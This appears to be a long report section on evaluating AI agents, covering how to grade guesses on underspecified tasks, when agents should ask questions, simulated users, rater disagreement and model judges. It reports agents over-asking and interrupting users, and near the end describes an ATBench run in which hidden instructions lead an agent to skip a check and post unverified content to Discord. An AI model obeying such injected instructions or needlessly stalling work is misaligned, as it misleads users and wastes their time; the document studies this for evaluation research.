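| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The researchers removed the restrictions from the task and then graded the agents on whether they obeyed them, so the zero in the last row is weaker evidence against the agents than it looks. Asking didn't help either, because nobody replied, so an agent that rightly stopped to ask left the task incomplete.

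The reference-task problem arises when researchers remove information from a task but the grader still accepts only results that fit the original. The reduced task can be read in new ways, so an agent can make a choice it allows and still fail because of a sentence the agent never saw. Overspecified tests have the same fault, but here the researchers have built it into every task.

Scoring an agent's guess at an ambiguous task against a single reference solution can badly distort its overall score. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) turned 750 short programming problems into 2,250 ambiguous ones by removing the goal, removing a technical requirement or replacing a precise term with a vague one, and kept the original solution as the reference. GPT-4o solved 89.0% of problems after clarification but only 8.9% when it had to write code from the ambiguous version. In one example, the ambiguous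 version omits the requirement that a list be in descending order, so a program that returns it in any other order fails.

A sensible programmer who could not ask for clarification would also have failed most of these ambiguous problems, though the paper calls ambiguity a "catastrophic failure mode". If every problem had ten equally plausible readings, someone who solves 89% of clear problems would pass 8.9% of the ambiguous ones by guessing. The drop in GPT-4o's pass rate is good evidence that the missing details mattered, but we can infer little from it about the quality of the model's code.

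Grading against the original task can also be too generous. If two backups fit the request and an agent guesses which one to delete, it gets full marks when it happens to guess right, even though it should have asked.

### Ways to grade a guess fairly

The simplest reply is to attribute the lost points to the missing information, not to errors by the agent. On this view, GPT-5.6 Luna's 6% without a client in SWE-Clar is only a baseline for measuring how much its questions helped. Huang and colleagues similarly estimate what would have happened if someone had answered the agents' questions. They replace the outcome of each run in which the agent asked a question with the same system's average on the full task. Estimated success rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but reaches only 3.2% when the constraints are missing, because agents rarely asked about restrictions they had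 no reason to suspect. This approach works for averages but cannot show whether a particular run should count as a failure.

Another reply is to remove the tasks that have become different but valid tasks. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, ran agents several times on each reduced task and sorted the tasks by what happened:

- outcome-critical, if every attempt failed
- divergent, if some attempts succeeded and the end states varied
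- benign, if the agent filled the gap correctly every time
- a new task, if every attempt failed the original checks in the same way and a model judge found that the agent had done what the reduced request asked

Removing a detail from a request can leave a clear request with a different answer. For instance, "find me all users between the age of 18–34" might become "find me all users". Of 233 office tasks with details removed, the researchers classified 146 as outcome-critical, 54 as divergent, 15 as benign and 18 as new, which they discarded.

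The filter misses some reasonable guesses. If a request has three sensible readings besides the original one, and different agents follow each of them, every attempt fails but the end states differ. The task is then counted as outcome-critical, even though each attempt may have satisfied an admissible reading. To catch these cases, a judge would have to compare every end state with the reduced request, not just those on which the agents agree.

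Scoring by damage avoids part of the problem, because some results are bad whatever the user meant. In the planning tasks of Tang and colleagues, the missing details are mostly facts about the day's conditions, such as a truck that has broken down. A plan that needs the truck will fail under any reading of the request. UnderSpecBench similarly records damage to protected objects, but it also counts a similar object as a wrong target even when the request could plausibly refer to it. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their checks accept only one safe action per task and may reject a defensible alternative.

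Even real damage does not prove that the agent was at fault, because it may have had no reason to suspect a problem or no way to ask. A fair score therefore also has to record whether somebody could have answered. If so, a costly guess is a fault of conduct. If not, the agent should take the safest useful step, state its assumption and leave irreversible actions undone. Evaluators can then grade the result and the conduct separately, as in these invented cases:

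| What happened | Result | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made a button blue, and the user preferred green | Preference-dependent | No fault, because a question would have cost more than the change |
| The agent deleted one of two matching backups, and it was the wrong one | Preference-dependent | Fault |
| The agent deleted one of two matching backups, and it was the right one | Preference-dependent, though the user is content | The same fault |
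| Nobody could answer, so the agent kept both backups and explained why | Incomplete | No fault |
| The agent asked, the user named a backup, and the agent deleted the other one | Objective error | No fault in asking |
| The agent stopped work to ask about the colour of a button | Incomplete | Minor fault, because the question cost more than it saved |

The two matching backups get the same verdict on conduct because the agent had the same information in both cases, and the outcomes differed only by luck. A team that also wants to record the harm can do so in a separate column.

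### Which questions are worth asking

An agent may know that it should ask and still ask about the wrong things. To test for this, Tang and colleagues paired facts that change the best plan with similar-sounding facts that don't. In a task about door-to-door rides, one vehicle's 10:00 return deadline changes the best route, but another's 10:40 deadline does not. Before submitting their first plan, four models learned, on average, 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the similar-sounding ones, apart from one model that hardly asked at all. In the largest group of tasks, the preference for useful facts disappeared.

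Across the 43 tasks, between 58% and 98% of the models' first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had every fact from the start. Part of this gap is due to the set-up, in which the simulated person answers only questions about specific objects. "Has anything changed today?" gets no useful reply, although a dispatcher would probably answer it. The rule stops agents from collecting every fact with one question, but it also penalises them for asking what a sensible colleague would ask first.

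In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which details are most useful for fixing software. They removed different kinds of information from issues in SWE-bench Verified, and an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Details of the error, such as the message or the point where the program crashed, had the strongest link with success, and descriptions of what the program should have done had a weaker one. The margins of error overlap, so this ranking is tentative.

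A useful question also has to be one that the user can answer. Someone who reports a bug can usually share the error message or the version of Python they use, but probably doesn't know the order in which a program's internal components run. The researchers trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask about the most useful details and to avoid questions that users couldn't answer. Another agent then used the replies to attempt 250 issues:

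| Who asked the questions | Questions per issue | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent saw the full issue | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI leads GPT-5 by only three issues, so its main advantage is that it asks 41% fewer questions. When the researchers left answerability out of the training, the success rate fell to 24.4%. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its context with useless material. That is possible, but GPT-5 nano's questions were no more answerable and still raised the success rate to 29.6%.

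Agents can avoid some questions by looking for the answer first. In the Ambig-SWE tests, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code before asking anything. It got nearly as much information from about four questions per issue as Qwen 3 Coder got from six. Asking a question whose answer is in the repository is also a fault in the agent's conduct, though usually a minor one.

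### Asking too much

A benchmark that scores only the final result encourages agents to ask about everything, because questions don't lower their score. In Pu and colleagues' tests on tasks that require many different tools, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%. Both gained 32 percentage points from being able to ask. GPT-5.2 also asked more questions per attempt, so it would have interrupted users more for the same improvement. Gemini 3 Flash asked in only half of its attempts and gained 21 points.

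Some benchmarks penalise delay by counting the turns an agent needs to recover a missing detail. ClarEval's average includes only the details the agent did recover, so an agent that gives up early can get a better score. CodeLlama-70B averaged 1.6 turns and recovered 39% of the missing requirements, while Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 1.9 turns and recovered 93%. Li and colleagues therefore add a combined score that gives full credit for a detail recovered in the first turn, less for later ones and none for those the agent never recovers. Counting turns still favours an agent that puts five questions in one message, even if the user needs ten minutes to answer them. Minutes of the user's time would be a better unit, and the ask-or-act rule already requires that figure.

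The right number of questions also depends on the person. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its user was in a live session, was working on other things, or was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions in the live session and 124 of the executive. The questions raised its average score by 25.6 points in the live session and by 16.7 for the executive. Users might disagree about whether the additional gain of about 9 points justifies 142 more questions.

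These users have different values of $q$ in the rule. If a mistake would take 15 minutes to correct and the chance of error is 30%, the expected loss is 4.5 minutes. The agent should then ask a user who loses 3 minutes to a question, but not one who loses 10 minutes of concentration to every interruption. A grader who penalises either choice without knowing the user may be applying their own preference about interruptions. The deployer can settle this by stating in the agent's instructions when it should interrupt. Model judges can introduce a similar bias if they mark down replies that ask for clarification, which is a problem with how ratings are collected.

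Records from deployed agents confirm that habits vary. Anthropic studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, in early 2026. On the hardest goals, Claude stopped to ask a question in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the study's figures as repeated by Cosmic, a software company. CFA UK reports that new users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often. Anthropic's explanation, as described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, is that they have stopped checking every step and intervene when something goes wrong.

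Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* lists the most common reasons Claude paused. In 35% of cases it offered a choice between approaches, in 21% it asked for diagnostic information, and in 13% it was clarifying a vague request. These figures do not show whether Claude asked at the right moments. A choice between approaches may be worth asking about if the wrong one would waste a day, but not if either would do, so an evaluator would need to know the consequences of a wrong choice.

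### Simulated users who reveal too much

Most of these experiments simulate the user with a language model, which tends to be unusually helpful. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated user in Ambig-SWE may be more cooperative than real users. In SWE-Clar, a second model also checks each of the client's replies for accuracy and completeness before the agent sees it. This makes the test fairer to the agent, since a bad reply cannot cause a failure, but the gain from 6% to 49% is probably larger than an agent would achieve with a hurried client.

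Tang and colleagues compared people with simulated users by having 19 people play the user in 79 sessions. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, people often said only that it was wrong, leaving out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies. An ordinary simulated user left it out in 7%. Both were told to answer only questions about specific objects, so that instruction alone cannot explain the gap.

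With the simulated user, 48.5% of the agent's first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 32.9% with people. After corrections, the share was slightly lower with the simulated user, at 6.1% compared with 7.6%. The simulated user supplies the missing fact as soon as the agent gets something wrong, so a benchmark that scores only the final plan would miss much of what the agent failed to ask.

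They then built a simulated user that copies the human patterns, including short replies and bare rejections. It withheld the correcting fact in 48% of replies after a wrong plan, close to the human rate, and only about 1% of its answers were wrong or invented. The participants were not experts in the tasks, so real dispatchers or nurses might answer differently. A deployer can likewise record how its own staff answer the agent and adjust the simulated user until its replies match theirs.

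## Collecting ratings that separate slips from real differences

When one reviewer out of twenty accepts a result that the others reject, an evaluator can ask that reviewer why. A team with thousands of verdicts needs a method that takes less work, and has to plan it before rating starts, because votes alone don't show why reviewers disagree.

### What an even vote can hide

Suppose ten reviewers judge the refund in the Lisbon run, and five pass it and five fail it. Perhaps all ten find both verdicts reasonable, and each picked one more or less at random. Ten people choosing at random split five to five about 25% of the time, and six to four or closer about 66% of the time. Perhaps five reviewers are sure that a moved conference counts as "a serious change of circumstances" and the other five are sure that it doesn't. Or perhaps all ten would fail the run on reflection, but five overlooked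 a line in the log where the agent refunded the wrong amount.

The vote is the same in all three cases, but two changes to the procedure tell them apart:

| What the reviewers think | Forced vote | If they may mark both verdicts | After a careful second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten find both verdicts reasonable | 5 pass, 5 fail | 10 mark pass, 10 mark fail | No change |
| Five firmly pass it and five firmly fail it | 5 pass, 5 fail | 5 mark pass, 5 mark fail | No change |
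| All ten would fail it, but five missed the wrong amount | 5 pass, 5 fail | 5 mark pass, 5 mark fail | 0 mark pass, 10 mark fail |

If everyone finds both verdicts reasonable, the company can leave the agent as it is. If its reviewers are firmly divided, it needs a clearer refund rule, because any decision will look wrong to half of them. If five reviewers slipped, the agent made an objective error and the policy may be fine.

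### Having raters review their own explanations

*VariErr NLI* describes a way to get a second look from every rater. Its 500 items are pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence is true, false or undecided if the first one is true. Three steps separate errors from real differences:

1. Four annotators label every pair, choosing more than one label if several fit, and write a one-sentence explanation for each label. They produced 1,933 explanations.
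2. At least a month later, the same four people see all the explanations for each pair without names, including their own. They judge whether each explanation makes sense for its label.
3. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it accepts their own explanation for it.

One pair of sentences is about newspaper preprints, which are advertising inserts. They might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each according to the first sentence, and can cost as much as $5 according to the second.

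| Annotator | Label | Explanation, in short | Own later judgment | Colleagues who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undecided | The text gives a lowest price, not a highest one | Accepted | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | False | The text mentions cents, not $5 | Rejected | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | Undecided | The text gives no maximum price | Accepted | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | True | It is five dollars for a piece of newspaper | Rejected | 0 of 3 |

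A majority vote would return "undecided", but it would not show whether annotators 2 and 4 had slipped or honestly disagreed. Both abandoned their labels in the second round, so "true" and "false" count as errors. The case against "true" is much stronger, because nobody defended it. Two colleagues accepted the explanation for "false" though neither had chosen it, so an evaluator might reasonably keep "false" as a minority reading.

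Across the 500 pairs, the annotators gave 878 distinct labels, of which 129 (15%) were errors. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers kept only the labels that annotators still accepted as their own, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that most colleagues accepted. Some of this rise is automatic, since discarding unpopular labels leaves less to disagree about. But the pairs still had an average of 1.5 labels after the annotators withdrew their own errors, so much of the disagreement was real. The researchers had chosen pairs known to divide people, so the share of errors could be quite different in other datasets.

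The researchers also tested whether they could have found the same errors from votes. An earlier project had collected 100 crowd workers' votes on each pair. Of the 100 labels with the least support from the crowd, only 35 were errors. When the researchers ranked labels by how often the three colleagues had accepted the explanations, 47 of the bottom 100 were errors. A random 100 would have included about 15. Unpopular labels are therefore more likely to be errors, but most of them were still readings that somebody stood by. GPT-4, which also had the explanations, found 46 errors in its top 100, although it did worse than the colleagues over the full list. Much stronger models now exist, so a team could probably use one to pick out doubtful explanations for people to review.

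The method can fail in two ways. First, people can stand by a mistake. Of 153 explanations for "undecided" that failed at least one of the two checks, 92 failed only because colleagues rejected them, while the people who wrote them still approved. Second, people can give up a sound view because the other explanations on the page sound more confident. A team could reduce this second problem by having raters review their own explanation before they see anyone else's.

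The second round is time-consuming, but less so than the first. Each annotator spent about 26 hours writing labels and explanations, or roughly three minutes per pair, and about 15 hours judging them, or roughly two minutes per pair.

### Letting raters mark every reasonable verdict

A second look doesn't help when a rater finds both verdicts reasonable but the form accepts only one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call this format a forced choice. Their alternative is a response set, in which the rater marks every reasonable verdict. For a pass/fail question, the possible sets are pass only, fail only, and both.

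They model a vote as the result of three things:

$$O = F\,E\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ contains the share of raters who would accept each set of verdicts if they worked carefully. The matrix $E$ gives the chance that a slip turns one set into another, and $F$ gives the chance that a rater picks a particular verdict from a set when the form allows only one. $O$ is the resulting split of votes.

Suppose 20% of raters would accept only a pass, 20% only a fail, and 60% either one, and nobody slips. If those who accept either verdict choose "fail" two times out of three, the vote is 40% pass and 60% fail. If they instead choose "pass" two times out of three, the vote is 60% pass and 40% fail. The majority reverses even though each rater would still accept the same verdicts as before. In both cases, 80% of raters would accept a pass and 80% would accept a fail.

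Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if no rater ever slips, nobody can recover the raters' opinions from their votes unless the form has an answer for every possible set of verdicts a rater might find reasonable. A pass/fail form could meet this condition by adding an "either" option, if all raters know to choose it whenever they find both verdicts reasonable. They assume that all raters slip at the same rate on a given item and break ties in the same way. Real raters will differ on both, which makes the votes even harder to interpret.

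To use response sets on agent runs, a team can:

1. Ask the rater to mark every verdict that a competent reviewer could reasonably give.
2. Ask for the reading of the task that supports each marked verdict.
3. Provide a separate answer for "I can't tell from the record".
4. Calculate, for each verdict, the share of raters who marked it.

The second and third steps are additions to the published method. Without a stated reading, a rater in a hurry could mark both verdicts to avoid thinking about the case. The separate answer distinguishes missing evidence from real ambiguity, since a rater who lacks half the log has no basis for calling both verdicts reasonable. The annotators in *VariErr NLI* also had an "I don't know" option and used it 331 times.

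Response sets do not remove slips, because a rater who missed the wrong refund amount will still mark "pass". A team that expects both slips and ambiguous cases should therefore let raters mark several verdicts and later have them review their explanations.

### Sorting disagreements by cause

Teams often have old ratings but no way to question the raters. They can still read a sample of the disagreements and classify what caused them, as Zhang and colleagues did with two collections of chatbot preferences. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The researchers set aside pairs on which no annotator had more than a slight preference, and found that annotators diverged on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

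They drew up a list of ten causes from 100 such pairs in each collection. Several causes can apply to one pair, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request has several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for instance in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
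| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

The last row is the closest to a count of slips, but it also includes differences in judgment. It covers pairs in which a reply contains a mistake and annotators either missed it or disagreed about how much it mattered. In one example, a user asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a group of integers, and a reply recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator who doesn't know this has slipped, while one who notices a small factual mistake in an otherwise excellent reply and still prefers that reply has made a judgment.

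The list also has no row for annotators who misread the request or clicked the wrong button. The researchers inferred causes from the replies, so they could have attributed a careless click to a plausible cause such as a difference in length. Three of them also disagreed about some causes when they classified 50 new pairs from each collection, with a kappa just under 0.6. The figures are good evidence that mistakes in the replies explain only a minority of disagreements, but they can't show how many votes were slips.

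A team can use this method to decide where to spend its reviewing time. It should send disagreements about possible mistakes back to the raters, with the disputed sentence or action marked. It cannot settle a disagreement about length or format by collecting more votes, so the deployer has to choose a style or accept both.

### Choosing a model judge when people are divided

Developers usually check a model judge by measuring how often it agrees with the human majority. This can favour the wrong judge when many cases have more than one reasonable verdict. Suppose people and two model judges rate 100 runs, 40 of which are debatable. People tend to tick "fail" when both verdicts seem reasonable. Judge X considers the same verdicts reasonable as people do, but ticks "pass" on the debatable runs, so it matches them on only 60. Judge Y gets 20 of the 60 clear runs wrong but ticks "fail" on the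 debatable ones, so it matches them on 80. A team that chooses the judge with the higher agreement will pick Y, although X never gave a verdict that people would consider unreasonable.

This happens with real judges as well. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), a later version of Guerdan and colleagues' paper, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen the usual way performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. The loss should be small on tasks where most items have one reasonable answer.

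A case study in the first version shows how the choice can go wrong. People had rated online comments for toxicity, and the published data combine "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer. Some of the people who gave that answer might also have accepted "toxic", but nobody had asked them. The researchers therefore tried several assumptions and measured how often each judge would make the same decision as people about which comments to block:

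| Share of these people who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Agreement with the majority vote favoured Sonnet in every row because the votes never changed. The right choice of judge depends on a number that the dataset doesn't contain. A team could estimate that number before choosing a judge by asking a small group of raters for response sets. If the team can't collect new ratings, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the full split of human votes with the split of the judge's repeated answers, not just the two majorities.

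In their simulations, the way people and models broke ties affected the choice of judge more than slips did. Human slips lower every judge's measured agreement, so they often leave the order of the judges unchanged. Slips matter more when a team wants to know how many runs are bad, especially if raters tend to slip in one direction. A judge can get the overall pass rate right by wrongly passing as many runs as it wrongly fails, so a team should check individual decisions too.

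Model judges are also inconsistent. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that they can give different scores to the same text on repeated runs. Running a judge several times reveals this noise, but it doesn't reproduce the range of human opinion. A judge that returns "fail" ten times out of ten may consistently favor one side of a question that divides people.

### How model judges treat refusals and questions

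Zhang and colleagues tested how often a model judge picked a winner when comparing two replies. Ideally, the judge would rate the replies as tied much more often when people are divided.

| Human opinion of the two replies | Judge named a winner, MultiPref | Judge named a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the better reply | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreement on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Divided | 73.8% | 57.3% |
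| Strongly divided | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge picked a winner about as often when people were strongly divided as when they agreed, so its verdicts did not show where people would disagree about which reply was better. It could detect when two replies were equally good, since it declared more ties when people saw a tie.

When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse, the judge chose the compliant reply in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. When both replies refused, it preferred those that recommended professional help or proposed a solution. A plain statement that the model could not help was chosen only 22% of the time.

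Clarifying questions also scored poorly. On a set of underspecified requests, they averaged 6.94 out of 10, while replies that answered several interpretations at once averaged 8.48. The judge may have been right, since a user with a simple question may well prefer two short answers to a delay. But an agent that is unsure which of two backups to delete can't delete both, so it ought to ask, and a judge with the same preference would penalise it for asking.

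The researchers found similar cases in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a model judge to score replies to real requests. They read the 50 prompts whose replies they expected people to disagree about most. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. Another eight prompts were underspecified. In six of those, a model asked for clarification, and that model lost five times. Six cases is a small sample, and a newer judge might behave differently. A team can test its own judge with pairs of runs that differ only in whether the agent asked a necessary question.

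Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks, and they trained models to find them. Given one pair that divides people and one on which they agree, their best model picks out the divisive pair about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is useful for choosing which prompts to read first, but not accurate enough to remove prompts automatically. In agent evaluations, removing divisive prompts would also discard many of the tasks that test whether an agent asks when it should. A team could instead keep these tasks, have people grade them, and report the results separately.

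### More raters or more items

Each extra rating of one run uses money that could have paid for a rating of another. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) studied this tradeoff at Google Research. They built a simulator from collections of human ratings, including 107,620 social media comments labelled for toxicity and 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. The simulator compares two models that differ in quality and checks whether a given number of items and raters is enough to detect the difference.

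Researchers found that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that a reliable picture of human opinion often takes more than ten. The best balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item depends on what the team wants to measure. If it only compares a model with the majority vote, more items help more than extra raters. If it wants to measure the range of opinion, it needs more raters per item. About 1,000 ratings in total can be enough with the right balance, but a larger number can still give unreliable results with the wrong one.

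A simple calculation shows why small panels measure division so badly. Suppose opinion on a run is evenly split. A panel will still sometimes produce a majority of at least 80%, just by chance:

| Raters per run | Runs that 1,000 ratings cover | Chance that an even split looks like 80% agreement or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 10.9% |
| 20 | 50 | 1.2% |

With five raters, more than a third of the most divisive runs would seem to have fairly clear agreement. But a team that only wants an agent's average pass rate would usually learn more from 200 runs than from 50.

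These results are about measuring opinion. For finding slips, raters' training may matter more than their number. *VariErr NLI* ranked labels only by how many raters had chosen them. Of the 100 lowest-ranked labels, 42 were errors when the raters were its four trained annotators, compared with 35 when they were 100 crowd workers. The paper takes this as a sign that a few highly trained raters are enough to find errors reliably. If a team suspects carelessness, it should probably pay for better-trained raters or a second look before a bigger panel. Guerdan and colleagues' simulations also suggest that a better form can replace some raters. When the form had an answer for every possible set of verdicts, one rating per item was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings on a form that didn't.

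### Splitting the variation into parts

With the right data, a team can use the measurement framework from Chew and colleagues to decide what to fix. If most of the variation in ratings comes from the items, they recommend clearer items and instructions. If it comes from stable differences between raters, a team should preserve the disagreement and learn more about those raters.

An analysis of the second round of *VariErr NLI* covers 7,710 judgments of whether an explanation made sense. The judgments varied widely between reviewers (a standard deviation of 1.08 on the model's scale) and between items (0.97), but much less between the people who had written the explanations (0.13). Whether an explanation was judged to make sense therefore depended much more on who reviewed it than on who wrote it. If a team relies on one reviewer to catch slips, its results will also reflect how strict that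 reviewer is.

Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's explanations more often than their general strictness would predict (0.48). Chew and colleagues see this as a sign of shared interpretations, but acknowledge that two people may agree because they use the same shortcut. The pairs also include annotators judging their own explanations, so self-preference may explain part of the effect.

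The two definitions of error gave opposite results on ambiguous items. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times higher than on other items, but the odds that the annotator later rejected it were about a third lower. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because the researchers used the annotations to identify ambiguous items. The lower odds of self-rejection are more informative. People who disagreed on these items mostly stood by their answers, so it would have been wrong to treat every departure from the consensus as a slip.

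If each rater judges each run only once, a team can't tell a momentary slip from a lasting difference of opinion. Chew and colleagues recommend repeating ratings, having the same raters judge the same items, and recording each rater's background. A team that can't repeat every rating could have each rater judge a tenth of the runs again after a few weeks.

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates of each rater's habits to score AI systems. Its model calculates how likely each response is to be correct, partly correct or incorrect, given who rated it and how strict those raters usually are. It then awards partial credit, so a response with a 60% chance of being correct and a 30% chance of being partly correct gets $0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ points. A majority vote might give the same response a full point.

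They tested how much the ranking of systems changed when they left out some raters. On a set of chatbot comparisons with 65 annotators, where only 16.6% of responses got a unanimous verdict, their method gave steadier rankings than majority voting. On two datasets with more agreement, every method gave perfectly stable rankings, but each dataset compared only two systems. On a small medical dataset, majority voting was slightly steadier, probably because there were too few ratings to estimate any rater's habits.

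This method usefully steadies rankings, but it cannot separate slips from preferences. It assumes that every response has one true level of correctness, so it treats a rater with an unusual but defensible view as unreliable and gives that view less weight. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that such models could hide genuine minority perspectives. On the refund question, the model might label three managers "too strict" when they just read the policy differently.

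### Adapting the methods to agent runs

All these studies asked people to rate sentences, comments or chatbot replies. An agent run can contain hundreds of actions, and a reviewer may need half an hour to read it, so the methods need several changes to work for runs this long.

Raters should judge individual decisions before they judge the whole run, since two reviewers who both fail the Lisbon run may have different faults in mind. A rating form should have fields for the step, the verdict on that step, and the sentence in the request or policy that supports the verdict. A rater would then write "Step 14 refunds the fare, and the policy doesn't mention moved conferences" instead of "Bad refund," so that a colleague can check the claim.

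Slips are also likely to take a different form, because a rater can easily miss a line in a long log, whereas someone comparing two sentences has usually seen all the evidence. If a rater passes a run without mentioning a fault that a colleague found, the second round should show the rater the step with the fault and ask for a new verdict. It should also include some steps that nobody criticised, or raters will learn to expect a fault in every step they are shown.

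Hindsight is a bigger danger when rating agents than when rating text. A reviewer who knows that the traveller hated the aisle seat may decide that the agent should have asked about it. To judge the agent's conduct fairly, the reviewer should first see only what the agent had seen when it acted, decide which actions would have been reasonable, and then read on. Early mistakes also affect later steps. If the agent books the wrong date and then reserves a hotel to match, the hotel booking is wrong for the traveller, but it follows from the first error. The rating form should let raters link the two so that one mistake doesn't count twice.

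Few teams have time for ten people to read every run in full. With 100 runs that each take 20 minutes to read, that would take 333 hours. Two raters could read every run in about 67 hours. If they disagreed on 15 runs, as in the earlier example of kappa, eight more people could spend five minutes on the disputed step in each, adding ten hours. This is reasonable only if five minutes is enough to understand the step, so these extra raters also need a short, neutral account of what came before it.

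The two original raters may also have missed the same fault or shared the same unusual view of the policy. A third person should therefore read a random sample of the 85 runs on which they agreed. Reading ten would take a little over three hours and bring the total to about 80 hours. If the third reader finds faults in several of them, more people should read the remaining runs before the team trusts the agreement.

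## What annotators of agent runs agree on

In 2026, researchers who had people label agent runs reported agreement of 98.6% in one case and 40.3% in another. Much of that gap comes from what people were asked, since they usually agree on whether a run succeeded but often disagree about why it failed.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu et al., 2026) had nine graduate students judge whether agents had completed tasks on Android phones. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) asked the same question about agents that operate desktop computers. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) asked which step had caused a failure, as did *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin et al., 2026), which calls its set of labelled runs TrajErrBench. *ATBench* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) had annotators classify what went wrong in unsafe runs. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna et al., 2026) stopped runs at a risky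 moment and had people label what the agent thought and did next.

| Question | Study | Sample | Raters per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the run succeed? | Wang and colleagues | 931 phone runs | 2 to 4 | 88.4% of pairs |
| Did the run succeed? | Hu and colleagues | 30% of three agents' desktop runs | 2 | 89.2% to 98.6%, kappa 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Was the next action safe? | Shang and colleagues | 84 actions | 3 | 88.9%, alpha 0.76 |
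| What type of response was it? | Shang and colleagues | 77 actions | 3 | 78.4%, alpha 0.73 |
| Did the agent recognise the risk? | Shang and colleagues | 82 pieces of reasoning | 3 | 63.8%, alpha 0.51 |
| Where did the risk come from, and what harm followed? | Li and colleagues | 50 unsafe runs | 3 | 80% to 88% match with the final labels |
| How did the agent fail? | Li and colleagues | The same 50 runs | 3 | 60% to 72% match with the final labels |
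| Which step caused the failure? | Qi and colleagues | 400 customer-service runs | 3 | 91.2% of pairs, kappa 0.91 |
| Which step caused the failure? | Qi and colleagues | 86 coding runs | 3 | 66.7% of pairs, kappa 0.67 |
| Which step caused the failure? | Zhang and colleagues | 294 failed runs | 2 or 3 | 40.3% of pairs |

These measures are not directly comparable. About half of the phone runs succeeded, so raters who guessed would agree about half the time, and 88.4% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.77. One desktop agent failed nearly all its tasks, so raters would often agree by chance, and 98.6% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.86. For the other two desktop agents, the paper reports the same figures for agreement between people as for agreement between people and a model judge. This may be a copying error, so those figures deserve less weight.

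The ATBench percentages measure how often each annotator matched the benchmark's final label, not how often annotators matched each other. If two annotators each match the final label on 67% of runs, independently of each other, both will match it on about 45% of runs. The ATBench annotators probably agreed with each other less than 67% of the time, unless they tended to choose the same label when they departed from the final one.

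Agreement on safety was fairly high partly because the question was narrow. Each AURA-Eval scenario includes a written description of its risk, and an action is safe if it avoids or properly guards against that risk. Shang and colleagues deliberately leave out whether a safe action is also the one people would want. Asking for confirmation, for example, can be safe but needlessly cautious, so two users could disagree about whether the agent should have asked and still give the same safety label.

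### How the agent failed

One ATBench run shows why people disagree about the type of failure. Hidden instructions lead an agent to skip a check and post an unverified summary of social media to Discord, a chat service. Annotators must choose one of 14 types of failure, and at least three fit. "Improper tool use" includes trusting a tool's output without checking it, "procedural deviation" includes leaving out a required step, and a third covers giving people unverified information.

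The guidelines tell annotators to choose the label most central to the chain of causes, but two careful people can weigh the same chain differently. They disagree about which category applies, since the agent acted wrongly under all three. Annotators choosing from ten categories of harm matched the final label about 85% of the time, so the number of options doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

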